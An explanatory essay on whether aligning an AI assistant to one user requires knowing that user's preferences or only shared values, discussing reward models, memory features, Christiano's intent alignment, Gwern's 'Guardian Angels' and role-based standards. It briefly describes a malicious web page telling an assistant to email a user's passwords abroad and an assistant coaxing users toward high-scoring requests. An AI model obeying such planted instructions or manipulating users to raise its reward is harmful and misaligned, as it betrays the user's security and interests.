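# Does aligning an AI assistant to one person require knowing that person's preferences, or only shared values?

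## What it means to align an assistant to one person

AI alignment is the work of getting artificial intelligence (AI) systems to act as people intend. Much of the writing about it concerns humanity as a whole or everyone who uses a product. A narrower question is what it means to align one assistant to one user. An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions, writes, searches and increasingly carries out tasks. It runs on a large language model, a system that learned to produce text from enormous amounts of it. The assistant can draw on what nearly everyone values and, if it has some way of finding out, on what this user in particular likes or cares about. Writers disagree about whether an assistant without that personal knowledge can be aligned to the user at all, and a good part of the disagreement comes from using the same words in different senses.

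### Booking a dinner

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a table for four on Friday, but the restaurant keeps its last tables for people who are celebrating something. The assistant could get one by inventing a birthday. Almost everyone would agree that it shouldn't, even without knowing anything about this user. A *value* is something a person thinks is worth caring about across many situations, such as honesty, security or achievement. *Shared values* are the ones that nearly everyone holds, or that a community has agreed an assistant should follow. Honesty is a shared value, so the assistant shouldn't lie to get a dentist appointment either.

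This user would rather eat Thai food than Italian. That is a *preference*, a particular person's ranking of one option over another, whatever the reason for it. It is also a *taste*, because the user doesn't think other people are wrong to choose Italian. The assistant cannot work out which cuisine to pick by reflecting on what people in general care about.

Users who share the same values may still rank them differently, and that ranking is what *value priorities* means. Suppose two people both value thrift and generosity to guests. One is taking his parents out for their anniversary and wants the good restaurant whatever the bill comes to. The other thinks it slightly indecent to spend that much on a meal, even for parents. A list of shared values doesn't help the assistant much here, because it includes both thrift and generosity without ranking them.

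Then the user adds "no meat". She may dislike meat, have an allergy, or think it wrong to kill animals for food. In each case she ranks the dish without meat over the dish with it, and the reason hardly matters as long as the restaurant has a decent vegetarian menu. It matters a great deal if the only free table is at a steakhouse that cooks its vegetables in beef stock. Someone who dislikes meat might go anyway. Someone with an allergy could end up in hospital. Someone with a moral conviction may refuse to go, and may not want to pay for her friends' steaks either, because moral convictions, unlike tastes, also apply to what other people do. So "no meat" can express a taste, a medical need that falls under a value everyone shares, or a moral view on which people differ, and an assistant needs to know which it is to deal with the steakhouse.

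*Privileged knowledge* is information about a particular user that the assistant has before the conversation begins, such as a profile, a history or stored memories. If the user types "no meat" into her request, the assistant knows her preference, but that knowledge is not privileged. People who say that an assistant must "know" its user do not always specify whether it must have her preferences beforehand or only learn them in time to act on them.

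### What training supplies and what the user supplies

Developers train current assistants towards a common standard, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two answers to a prompt and mark the better one. The developers use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, a second model that scores how good an answer is, and then adjust the assistant to produce answers with high scores. In the most common version, the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), and the modelled chance that a rater picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

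Suppose raters compare two replies to a request for dinner, one proposing an Italian restaurant and one a Thai restaurant, and 70 out of 100 pick the Italian. The fitted gap in score is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85, in favour of Italian. An assistant that picks the highest-scoring reply and has no other information will propose Italian to everybody, including the 30 who chose Thai, because the score depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who is asking. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that developers who train this way are optimising for an "average user" who may not exist, and that they collect judgements from a few thousand people and then serve billions. Pooling works much better for the invented birthday, where raters presumably agree whatever their tastes in food, so a single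 score loses nothing.

Developers also train assistants on a written set of principles for how the assistant should behave. A model judges or rewrites draft answers according to these principles, alongside the human raters or in place of them. Because the principles are the same for every user, they can include an instruction to respect each person's preferences, but not the preferences themselves.

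That has to come from somewhere else, and as of late 2026 an assistant can get it in several ways. The simplest is the prompt, which is whatever the user types. Users can also write standing instructions once and have them apply to every conversation. Memory carries details over from earlier conversations, often without anyone asking for it. Connected accounts let the assistant read the user's mail, files or calendar. Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?*, checked the makers' help pages on 6 September 2026 and found some form of each in all five assistants he compared.

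| Assistant | Memory | Standing instructions | Mail and files |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, limited on the free plan | 1,500 characters free, 5,000 paid | Depends on the app and the plan |
| Claude | Yes, on by default on personal plans | Yes | Standard connections free, plus one custom connection |
| Gemini | Yes, for adults with a personal account who let Google save their activity | Yes | Gmail and Drive, on the same condition about saved activity |
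| Grok | Yes | Yes | Open to all users |
| Perplexity | Yes | Only inside a project, up to 8,000 characters | Gmail, Drive and Dropbox, on Pro and Max plans only |

Memory has changed the most. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of its latest memory system, says that in 2024 ChatGPT mostly saved what users told it to remember, and that since April 2025 a background process has also built a profile of the user from past chats. OpenAI began releasing a stronger version on 4 June 2026, a date Bonifacic (2026) confirms in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can now draw on past chats, saved memories, standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, points out that a system, rather than a person, assembles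 the profile from asides, and that it reflects the system's reading of the user more than the user's own words.

In OpenAI's demonstration of ChatGPT's memory feature, a user types the same request for help with a trip to Singapore twice. Without memory, ChatGPT sends him to a food hall with more than eighty stalls on his first night. With memory, it prioritizes restaurants that take reservations, because he dislikes cramped seating. The example shows what privileged knowledge looks like in practice, but OpenAI picked it to sell the feature, so it is not evidence of how often memory helps.

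OpenAI and Anthropic differ in how they treat a user's avoidance of meat. OpenAI classes "I'm vegetarian" as a personal preference or constraint, and describes a test of whether ChatGPT suggests suitable dishes when a vegetarian user asks for meal ideas. An assistant could pass that test without knowing whether the user avoids meat because of squeamishness, illness or opposition to slaughter. Claude does not store information about a user's health, religious beliefs or certain other sensitive subjects unless the user turns that on, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Anthropic announced this change on 25 August 2026, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Anthropic's list of sensitive subjects does not mention diet, so Claude might remember that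 a user eats no meat but not that meat makes her ill, which would probably be the more useful fact if she were eating at a steakhouse.

### Two readings of "aligned"

An assistant that knows nothing about its user's tastes could be called misaligned or just badly informed, depending on how alignment is defined. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Paul Christiano (2018) proposed a definition that many people in the field have since used or disputed. An AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do."

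The important word is "trying", because Christiano means "aligned" to describe an assistant's motives, not its knowledge or ability. He gives the example of a human assistant who is doing their best for H. This person might misunderstand an instruction, miss a side effect of their actions, or notice it without realising that H would mind. Christiano counts these as mistakes by an aligned assistant. He concludes that an assistant who knew everything about H would make fewer mistakes and be a better assistant, but would not be more aligned.

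In Christiano's example, the assistant thinks H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano calls this behaviour aligned, and explains why with two terms from the philosophy of language. Read *de dicto* (roughly, "about what is said"), the sentence "the assistant is trying to get what H wants" means that the assistant aims to get whatever H wants. That is true, even though the assistant is wrong about what H wants. Read *de re* ("about the thing"), the sentence means that the assistant is trying to get the particular thing H wants. That is false, because H wants oranges and the assistant is trying to get apples.

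Whether alignment requires knowing the user's preferences depends on the same distinction. An assistant that doesn't know the user loves Thai food, and books an Italian restaurant as its honest best guess, is aligned *de dicto*. Alignment in that sense doesn't require knowing any fact about cuisine. But the assistant isn't aligned *de re* until it learns about the Thai food from a file, a question or a lucky guess. Two people can therefore agree on every detail of the booking and still disagree about whether alignment requires knowing the user's preferences.

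Christiano grants that the *de re* reading is defensible, but he likes it less because it brings in many further problems that he considers much less urgent and that probably require quite different techniques. In the comments on the post, a supporter explained the point about urgency by saying that a powerful system that is really trying to help may blunder, but is far less likely to cause something like human extinction than one that is not trying. Christiano later wrote there that he should not have used a definition to rank research problems, though he still thought it worth separating them. These are sensible reasons for dividing up research on very capable systems, but they do little for a diner with an allergy, who still has a complaint about the steakhouse even if the assistant meant well.

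One reader made a version of that complaint. Others in the field had described an aligned system as one that *reliably* pursues beneficial goals, and the reader argued that most people would say an assistant that comes home with oranges does this more reliably than one that comes home with apples. Christiano had answered in the same exchange that doing what the user wants is itself a beneficial goal, and that nobody can demand an assistant whose intermediate steps never turn out to be harmful, because that would take perfect knowledge of the world. He is right that perfection is too much to ask, but an imperfect assistant can still be much more reliable than one that guesses. The reader suggested adding an adjective instead of arguing over the word "alignment" alone, and "intent alignment" has since become a common name for Christiano's notion.

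A different critic asked how being wrong about what a user wants differs from pursuing something unrelated to it. If an assistant books the same steakhouse for everyone, never asks what they want, and ignores complaints, then saying it is "trying" to please each of them makes the word meaningless. Christiano's definition partly addresses this. He holds that an aligned assistant also tries to learn about the user's preferences in the way she would want, so it weighs whether a question is worth interrupting her. He adds that if an assistant cannot recognise or communicate with the user, it may make no sense to ask whether it is aligned with her. On his reading, then, an aligned assistant must be disposed to change course when it learns the user's preferences, though it need not know them beforehand.

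It is hard to say whether assistants trained on pooled ratings are trying to do what their user wants. Christiano warns against inferring motives from training. Natural selection optimised humans for reproductive success, but it does not follow that humans are after reproductive success. Likewise, an assistant that learned from everyone's choices is not necessarily aiming at what people in general like instead of what this user wants. Christiano finds the phrase "what H wants", where H is the human, even more troublesome than "trying", and explained in the discussion that he meant an idealised version of a person's wants, not whatever she wants at the moment. As the want becomes more idealised, it depends more on the user's value priorities, and an assistant can learn less about it from a stored list of favourite dishes.

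### Where the positions part

Some writers hold that an assistant cannot be aligned to a user without knowing that user's preferences, because shared standards don't determine what a particular person wants. Others hold that shared values are enough, since an honest and considerate assistant can infer the rest from the user's request. Many prefer *bounded personalisation*, in which the assistant adapts to the individual only within limits that are the same for everyone. These positions overlap. Gârbacea argues for learning individual preferences about as forcefully as anyone, but still wants accuracy and safety kept the same for all users.

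People disagree about whether shared values can be separated from individual tastes. A request for "no meat" makes this doubtful, since it could express either. They also disagree about how much knowing the user helps, and experiments have not settled the question. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) cites some studies in which personalised methods did better than methods that treat all users alike, and another in which the impersonal methods often did as well or better. Other disagreements are about whether an assistant can do without knowledge of the user or acquire it during use, and how much being known harms the user through lost privacy and exposure to flattery and manipulation.

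## The case that an assistant must know the individual

Gârbacea wants developers to replace pooled preferences with personal ones. People who ask about a technical concept may want a short definition or a long explanation with examples, and they may prefer formal notation or an analogy. She points out that none of them is wrong about quality, so these are differences of taste.

### Sixty users against forty

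In her main example, 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. The Bradley–Terry model, the formula that turned restaurant choices into scores earlier, scores the direct answer higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. As with the restaurants, even a small difference in scores is enough for an assistant that always picks the highest-scoring answer to give the direct answer every time, so 40% of users always get the answer they like less. With a 51 to 49 split, the same would happen to 49% of users.

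In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting behaviour. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives the resulting rule: the chance of an answer is proportional to its starting chance times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and a larger β means a stronger penalty. Suppose the assistant started out using both styles equally often. With β at 0.1, it gives the direct answer 98% of the time, and with β at 1, 60% of the time. The more even split is worse for users, though it sounds fairer, because the assistant still doesn't know who is asking and assigns the two styles at random. Users get the style they want 52% of the time, compared with about 60% when β is 0.1.

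Gârbacea adds that people differ on several things at once, such as formality, detail and communication style. Suppose each of these splits users 60 to 40, and the model follows the majority on each. If the three tastes are unrelated, about 22% of users get what they want on all three and about 6% get it on none. With ten such tastes, fewer than 1% get everything they want, so very few real people match the "average user". But the tastes may go together, perhaps because the same people grew up with the same conventions. If they coincide completely, the same 40% lose on everything and the other 60% get everything they want. Gârbacea says both that pooled training satisfies no one fully and that it systematically fails minorities. Both can happen, but the more the losses fall on one minority, the less true it is that the model fully satisfies no one.

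Counting winners and losers also leaves out how much each person loses, because raters record which answer they prefer but not how strongly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms the few who needed to know how they could afford college.

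Pooling can even produce an answer that hardly anyone strongly wants. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally large groups who judge summaries. One group loves long summaries, another loves short ones, and the third mildly prefers medium ones. A model trained on their pooled comparisons ranks medium summaries first, although long or short ones would satisfy users more on average. Gârbacea calls this kind of outcome "preference mediocrity".

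### A score that depends on the user

The remedy is to make the score depend on the user. In the simplest version, user u's score for an answer is r(answer) + d(answer, u), a shared term plus a personal one.

Suppose each user picks her favourite style in 88% of comparisons, a gap of 2 points in the Bradley–Terry model. If 60 users prefer directness and 40 prefer caveats, the direct answer wins about 58% of all comparisons, and the pooled gap is only 0.3 points. Anonymous data would look the same if every user were nearly indifferent and picked the direct answer 58% of the time. If developers record who chose what, they can add a personal term of about +1.7 for users who like directness and −2.3 for those who like caveats, so that each user's preferred answer scores highest. A new user has no record, so her personal term is zero and the assistant treats her as the average user.

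This is the most exact form of the argument for knowing the individual, and scoring without any knowledge of the user does fail in the way Gârbacea describes. But the score also depends on the prompt. A user who types "just tell me, no caveats" has supplied the missing information without a profile or history. The 40% who lose are the ones who don't say what they want, because it doesn't occur to them or they are tired of repeating it. Gârbacea rightly counts repeated prompting as a burden on users, but this is a smaller complaint than the one she starts with.

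It is also unclear how often real ratings contain personal differences worth modelling. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, built a reward model that splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation. In one run on simulated users with opposite tastes, a user's own score predicted 91% of her held-out choices, against 52% for a single shared score. On two large collections of real ratings, however, removing the personal part made no measurable difference. They caution that the method could have missed preferences that were weaker or showed up differently in the data. But if those raters had disagreed as sharply and consistently as the 60/40 crowd, the method would probably have detected it.

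### What Arrow's theorem adds

Gârbacea also appeals to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking can always meet four conditions. The first is that the collective ranking must be consistent, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C. The second is that if everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. The third is that the group's ranking of A against B must depend only on how each person ranks those two options. The fourth is that no single person may dictate the result.

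She offers this only as "conceptual motivation", because Arrow's theorem concerns rankings of separate options, while a reward model fits continuous scores to probabilities. She is right to be careful, since her own 60/40 example has only two options, and a majority vote between two options meets all four conditions. She takes from Arrow the more modest point that no way of combining different preferences is neutral, so developers who average them are making a choice about values, whether or not they see it that way.

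A result from Siththaranjan and colleagues fits her case more closely. They proved that, given unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is an answer's average chance of beating another answer. Borda count is a voting rule that breaks Arrow's condition about third options. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half of the users score two answers at 6 and 1, and the other half score them at 3 and 9. Pooled training ranks the second answer first. If the developers add a third answer that everyone scores at 2, the first answer moves to the top, although nobody has changed their mind about either. The answer a user gets can therefore depend on which other answers the raters saw. Scoring answers separately for each user would avoid this problem, because there would be no need to combine different users'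 preferences.

### Is one assistant good enough for everyone?

Gârbacea considers the objection that training on pooled preferences already works well enough. Hundreds of millions of people use the resulting assistants, most of them may be satisfied, and the gains from personalising may not justify the complexity, cost and safety risks. She replies that satisfied users have nothing to compare their assistant with, and that a good average can hide a minority whom the assistant serves badly.

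The point about averages is sound. In the 60/40 example, the 60% approval could come entirely from people who like directness. The point about comparison is a prediction that users would prefer the personal answer if they saw both. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a relevant experiment, in which 87 people compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. The model wrote one answer with access to memories about the person and the other without. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%, and rated the rest about the same. When the instructions encouraged the model to use personal context wherever possible, those figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. Giving a model nine stored notes is a crude way to personalise, and people might prefer the answers a better method produces. Still, these users had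 the comparison that Gârbacea says is missing, and they showed no clear preference for the answers written with memories.

Gârbacea also calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models predict the choices of users with common and uncommon tastes. On one dataset, a plain Bradley–Terry model predicted 79% of the majority's choices and 31% of the minority's. Random guessing would get 50%, so the model was probably applying the majority's taste to everyone. Two existing personalised methods did hardly any better for the minority, at 31% and 34%. A third reached 70%, and the paper's own method reached 74%, while accuracy for the majority fell by less than half a percentage point. So something close to a Pareto improvement is possible, at least in predicting choices.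 Adding a personal term to the model doesn't guarantee it, because most of the training data still comes from the majority.

### Do people have stable preferences to learn?

Another objection is that preferences shift with mood, context and framing, and that what people say they want often contradicts what they choose. An assistant that adapts to these preferences may just be fitting noise. Gârbacea replies that some preferences, such as communication style, are fairly stable, while others, such as tolerance for risk, ought to vary with the situation, so an assistant should learn the two kinds on different timescales. She concludes that unstable preferences call for more sophisticated modelling rather than less personalisation.

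This works only if there is a preference to model. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that there often isn't. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or made up an opinion on the spot from whatever seemed relevant. They say developers should check that a rater has stable preferences before personalising a reward model to that rater. They accept that many judgements are real, especially when one answer is clearly better, and worry more about abstract or value-laden questions. This is a difficulty for Gârbacea, who wants assistants to learn people's values as well as their formatting preferences.

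In a small stability test within the memory experiment, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again after three days and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. This would happen if everyone had a fixed preference and reported it correctly 80% of the time, since two reports would then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. In that case Gârbacea is right, and five independent comparisons on the same point would identify the preference about 94% of the time. But it would also happen if people had firm preferences about 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 64%, and no amount of modelling can predict random choices. People who had called one answer "much better" repeated their choice 74% of the time, against 59% for "slightly better", which suggests a mixture of the two. Her reply therefore holds for strong, recurring preferences, and an assistant that personalises everything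 else may well be fitting noise.

### Guardian Angels

In *Guardian Angels* (2025), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposes replacing the universal assistant with a separate model for each person, trained to emulate that person's personality, values and preferences. The user would decide what is worth doing, and the model would do it as she would, but better and in far greater quantity. Gwern himself aims to become a hundred times more productive. He now finishes less than one good essay a month and would like to approve one to three a day written entirely by the model.

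Gwern thinks that generally good values are not enough. He argues that training on what the average rater likes produces bland work, and that great writing may be neither helpful, harmless nor honest. Chatbots still imitate him badly, although he has published millions of words. He also suspects that a company's assistant ultimately serves the company.

His most interesting reason is security. A universal assistant must be ready to do anything that any user might legitimately want. If a malicious web page tells it to email the user's passwords to an address in Russia, it cannot rule out that the request is legitimate, because a security researcher might want that done. An assistant that knows its user has no business in Russia has grounds to refuse. Here the assistant needs personal knowledge to act on a value that everyone shares. But that knowledge consists of facts about the user's circumstances,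 which a general assistant could also have, and it could ask when in doubt. A reader in the discussion of *Guardian Angels* doubted that emulation would add much protection, since an attacker could pose as a source of information about the user's own personality.

To build such a model, Gwern would start with one that has learned from varied text and has not been trained into a single chatbot character. He would train it on the user's emails, chats and writings until it could predict what she would say. It would then keep learning during use through *dynamic evaluation*, which adjusts the model's internal weights as new text comes in. To stop the model from forgetting its general skills, he would mix in a little old training data. The memory features in today's assistants only add notes to the model's input and don't change its weights, so Gwern complains that an hour spent correcting an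 assistant is wasted.

Gwern would also have the model ask the user questions. He would keep several versions of the model and compare their predictions of what the user would want. Where they disagree, the model is uncertain and should ask, choosing the questions whose answers would teach it most. He borrows from a method called DAgger, in which an expert corrects a learner in the situations it gets into, and the learner then trains on the corrections. The model would ask many questions at first and later only a few hard ones a day. He thinks this is feasible because the main differences between people, in personality or moral values, may take only thousands of bits to describe, so a few good questions can teach the model more than years of passively collected data.

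Gwern estimates that learning during use costs at least three times as much as ordinary use, and says designers should plan for more than $1,000 a month per user. He rates his confidence in the proposal as "possible". His prototype, which would be trained on about a gigabyte of his own text, was still being planned when he last revised the essay in June 2026.

Several readers questioned the aim of Gwern's proposal more than its engineering. One asked what the model should do for someone addicted to online sports betting, who wants better odds and also wants to stop. Gwern's general answer is to ask the user, but she may answer differently on Saturday night and on Sunday morning. Another reader objected that a model that copies a person's values won't necessarily help her. If she wants to be the most admired writer in her field, a faithful copy may seek that admiration for itself. The same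 reader thought that Gwern had hidden most of the alignment problem in the phrase "with higher quality", since alignment researchers are already trying to make models smarter without corrupting their values. Gwern says that his proposal cannot solve alignment in general, and that he only needs a model's values to drift slowly enough not to matter within a human lifetime. That may be a reasonable aim for a model that writes essays, but it doesn't explain where the higher quality would come from.

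Gârbacea wants common limits, but Gwern holds that in the privacy of a Guardian Angel, only the user should shape the model's values, and her ethics are none of the developer's business. If she tells small lies to get what she wants, a faithful emulation of her would invent the birthday and book the table.

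## The case that shared values are enough

A user who tells small lies may be happy for her assistant to invent the birthday. If the assistant refuses anyway, it is following a standard that doesn't come from her. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that developers should aim at standards of this kind even when an assistant serves only one person. They would align the assistant with the standards of its social role, so that it does what a good assistant does. They reject what they call preference matching, the idea that an assistant is aligned with someone when it satisfies her preferences as fully as possible. They describe the paper as a broad review, not a decisive argument for any one thesis, and some of its steps are much stronger than others.

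### What a preference leaves out

A preference only puts two options in order. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call it a "thin" concept because it leaves out the reason for the order. That is why the assistant couldn't tell from "no meat" alone what to do about the steakhouse. Words such as "honest", "healthy" and "funny" express "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposed model, a person judges the options separately under each thick concept she cares about, weighs these judgements against each other as far as she can, and then chooses. Her preference results from this weighing, so an assistant that sees only her choice has to infer her values from it.

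It is hard to infer a person's preferences from her choices alone. The usual model of imperfect choice makes the probability of picking an option proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility to the person and β measures how reliably she picks what is better for her. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The choices depend only on the product of β and U, and changing the sign of both leaves the product unchanged. So a record of what a woman orders fits equally well whether she reliably orders what she likes or reliably orders what she hates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite earlier work by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that even a bias towards simpler explanations doesn't rule out such possibilities. People reject the second explanation because of what they know about human beings in general, not because of anything in the woman's record.

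Sometimes a person has no preference for an assistant to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country that offers material security and no political freedom. She may rank neither option above the other without thinking them equally good. Philosophers distinguish this from a tie by slightly improving one option. If the two were tied, a slightly higher salary abroad would settle the matter, and it may well not. No utility function can represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) cites experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference don't allow. An assistant that maximised a utility function would have to assign numbers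 to the woman's options anyway, and would then keep nudging her towards one country before she had made up her mind.

Preferences also change. When new information changes them, the assistant can aim at what the user would want if she were better informed. But preferences can also drift, or change because people deliberately take up new ways of life or come to want less when less is available. In those cases neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed, so the assistant needs another basis for choosing which to serve.

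An assistant that maximises satisfaction may even have a reason to change what the user asks for. Suppose each conversation earns a score that depends on the situation and the user's current request, and the assistant maximises the total over many conversations. If a difficult request, such as arranging care for her mother, usually earns 3 points and a request for a recipe earns 9, the assistant gains by coaxing her towards recipes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building assistants that rank outcomes within a given sequence of requests but have no preference between one sequence and another. They admit that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale.

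Most of these points count against relying on a stored list of preferences, but hardly at all against knowing the user. If a ranking captures too little about the user, the assistant should learn the reasons behind it, which takes more personal knowledge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that an assistant with a broad enough job would have to learn how each person's preferences arise and follow the underlying values. For narrow jobs such as buying groceries or planning a trip, they think developers can keep fitting a reward function to preferences, because people doing these things are usually willing to trade cost against quality. Booking a dinner is surely a job of this kind.

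The need to judge which preferences are acceptable does favour shared standards. Decision theory covers how to get what one wants, not whether one ought to want it. If the user wants the birthday lie, learning more about what she wants won't show why the assistant should refuse.

### What a good assistant does for a stranger

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already train assistants on role standards, although the developers describe it as training on preferences. Developers usually ask raters how well an answer follows the instructions, or whether it is harmful or true, rather than which answer they would enjoy more. A rater can judge these things without consulting her own tastes. On this view, when 60% of raters favour direct answers and 40% favour caveats, they disagree about what a good answer contains, and some of them may be mistaken. The view is more convincing for accuracy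 than for length, because when both answers are accurate and follow the instructions, a rater has little except taste to go on.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch an ideal for general-purpose assistants, and most of it applies even when the assistant has never met the user. Suppose a stranger asks whether she should move her mother into a care home. A good assistant doesn't presume to know whether she is looking for permission or would rather keep her mother at home. It recognises that some choices are hard and that the options may not be comparable. It can explain what homes cost, what caring for her mother at home would involve and what to look for on a visit, and leave the decision to her. It also respects values that may matter more to her than her immediate request. If she mentions that she once promised her mother never to do this, the assistant can bring up the promise even though she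 has moved on to asking about fees. It respects other people too, in this case the mother. If the user wanted help tricking her mother into signing the papers, the assistant might try to dissuade her, or refuse.

The assistant needs no profile for any of this. But then she asks which of two homes to choose, one cheaper and the other ten minutes from her house. Good conduct towards strangers doesn't settle that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that such systems "still have to learn the preference of each user they assist". They treat this as separate from learning how to assist, and it is, but an assistant that knew only how to assist couldn't tell her which home to choose. In their view, shared standards govern how the assistant helps, and the user's preferences are among the facts that a good assistant has to work with.

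Someone also has to set the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone with a stake in a system negotiate them or, where that is impractical, that developers work out what those people would agree to. They expect people to agree on norms more easily than on how to rank everyone's preferences. Li applies the idea to hospitals, where nurses may learn to focus on holistic care and speaking up for the patient, and physicians on diagnosis and treatment, though both professions accept the same principles of medical ethics. Developers who pooled the two professions' judgements could miss this difference. Li also reports a study by Bergman and colleagues in which people from historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI and arrived at different ones from the developers'. A developer's standards can hardly be called shared until such people have had a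 say in them.

### Anthropic's standard for Claude

Anthropic published a standard of this kind for its assistant in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes how the company wants Claude to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. It ranks being ethical above being helpful, and says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, even with a white lie. This presumably rules out lying to a restaurant about a birthday, even if the user wouldn't mind.

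Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to care about a user's long-term flourishing as well as what she wants now. To keep Claude from imposing its own idea of a good life, they want it to draw on "humanity’s accumulated wisdom" about being a good presence in someone's life. People generally regard flattery, manipulation, encouraging isolation and enabling unhealthy habits as corrosive, and moralising and paternalism as disrespectful. They regard honesty, encouraging real connection and supporting a person's growth as signs of care. Claude can apply nearly all of this to someone it has just met.

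Wellbeing is one of five things that Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to attend to. The others are what the user is asking for, the goal behind the request, the unspoken standards an answer should meet, and the user's right to make decisions about her own life. All of these concern a particular person, but in their examples Claude can mostly work them out from the request and a general knowledge of people. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want a new argument. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug would probably like to hear about any others, and wouldn't want the program rewritten in another language.

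General knowledge is not enough for Claude to judge whether a user's dependence on it is acceptable. Askell and Carlsmith accept reliance that the user would endorse on reflection. Many people who ask for code don't want to learn to write it, and Claude can just give it to them. But if a user has said she wants to improve her own skills, finished code may be bad for her. So Claude needs to know her goal, and if she hasn't mentioned it, Claude has to infer it or ask. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous, but they list needless questions during simple tasks among the faults that make it annoying. They also warn it against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

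The document is evidence of what one company wants from its assistant, and Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude may not always live up to it. As a standard, it requires no privileged knowledge, but it requires Claude to take in what the user reveals.

### What makes a life go well

How much an assistant can do with general knowledge depends partly on what wellbeing is. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished three kinds of theory. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. Desire theorists hold that it goes well when the person gets what she wants. *Objective list* theories hold that some things are good or bad for people whatever they want. Parfit's examples of good things included knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and his examples of bad things included being deceived and being manipulated. Claude's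 "accumulated wisdom" somewhat resembles such a list, though Askell and Carlsmith offer it as common sense and not as a theory.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Rawls accepted that if this really is the man's nature, then counting grass is what is good for him. A list theorist would say that he is missing most of what makes a life worth living. An assistant that knew only what is good for people in general would suggest something like an evening class, which may be sound advice according to the list theorist. On Rawls's account, a map of local lawns would help the man more, and the assistant would have to know what he enjoys to suggest one.

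In practice, economists have usually treated the satisfaction of preferences as a stand-in for welfare. Li describes this tradition and the criticism that people may want things because they are misinformed or have adapted to hardship. This criticism gives general knowledge a role, since an assistant can often tell that a user is mistaken about a medicine or a mortgage without knowing anything else about her.

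The theories of wellbeing don't match the two sides of this debate as neatly as the grass-counter example suggests. An assistant that accepts a desire theory can still rely heavily on general knowledge, because most people want health, company and enough money, and a guess that this user does too will usually be right. An assistant that accepts a list theory still needs to know the user, because the items on the list are so general. Developing one's abilities may be good for everyone, but one person will do it through cello lessons and another through a welding course. If the user hates the cello, that is evidence that cello lessons are not the right way for her. Her wants therefore matter on both theories, since wellbeing consists of getting what she wants on a desire theory, and her wants are useful evidence about her wellbeing on a list theory.

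Rawls also described a middle case, *primary goods*, which a rational person wants whatever else she wants. They include rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. He meant them for judging whether a society treats its members fairly when they disagree about how to live, but they are also rather well suited to an assistant that doesn't know its user. A user is likely to be better off if the assistant saves her money, guards her passwords and warns her before a deadline closes off a choice, whether she plans to open a bakery or enter a convent. Researchers who work on *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's own actions can affect what happens next, have a similar aim.

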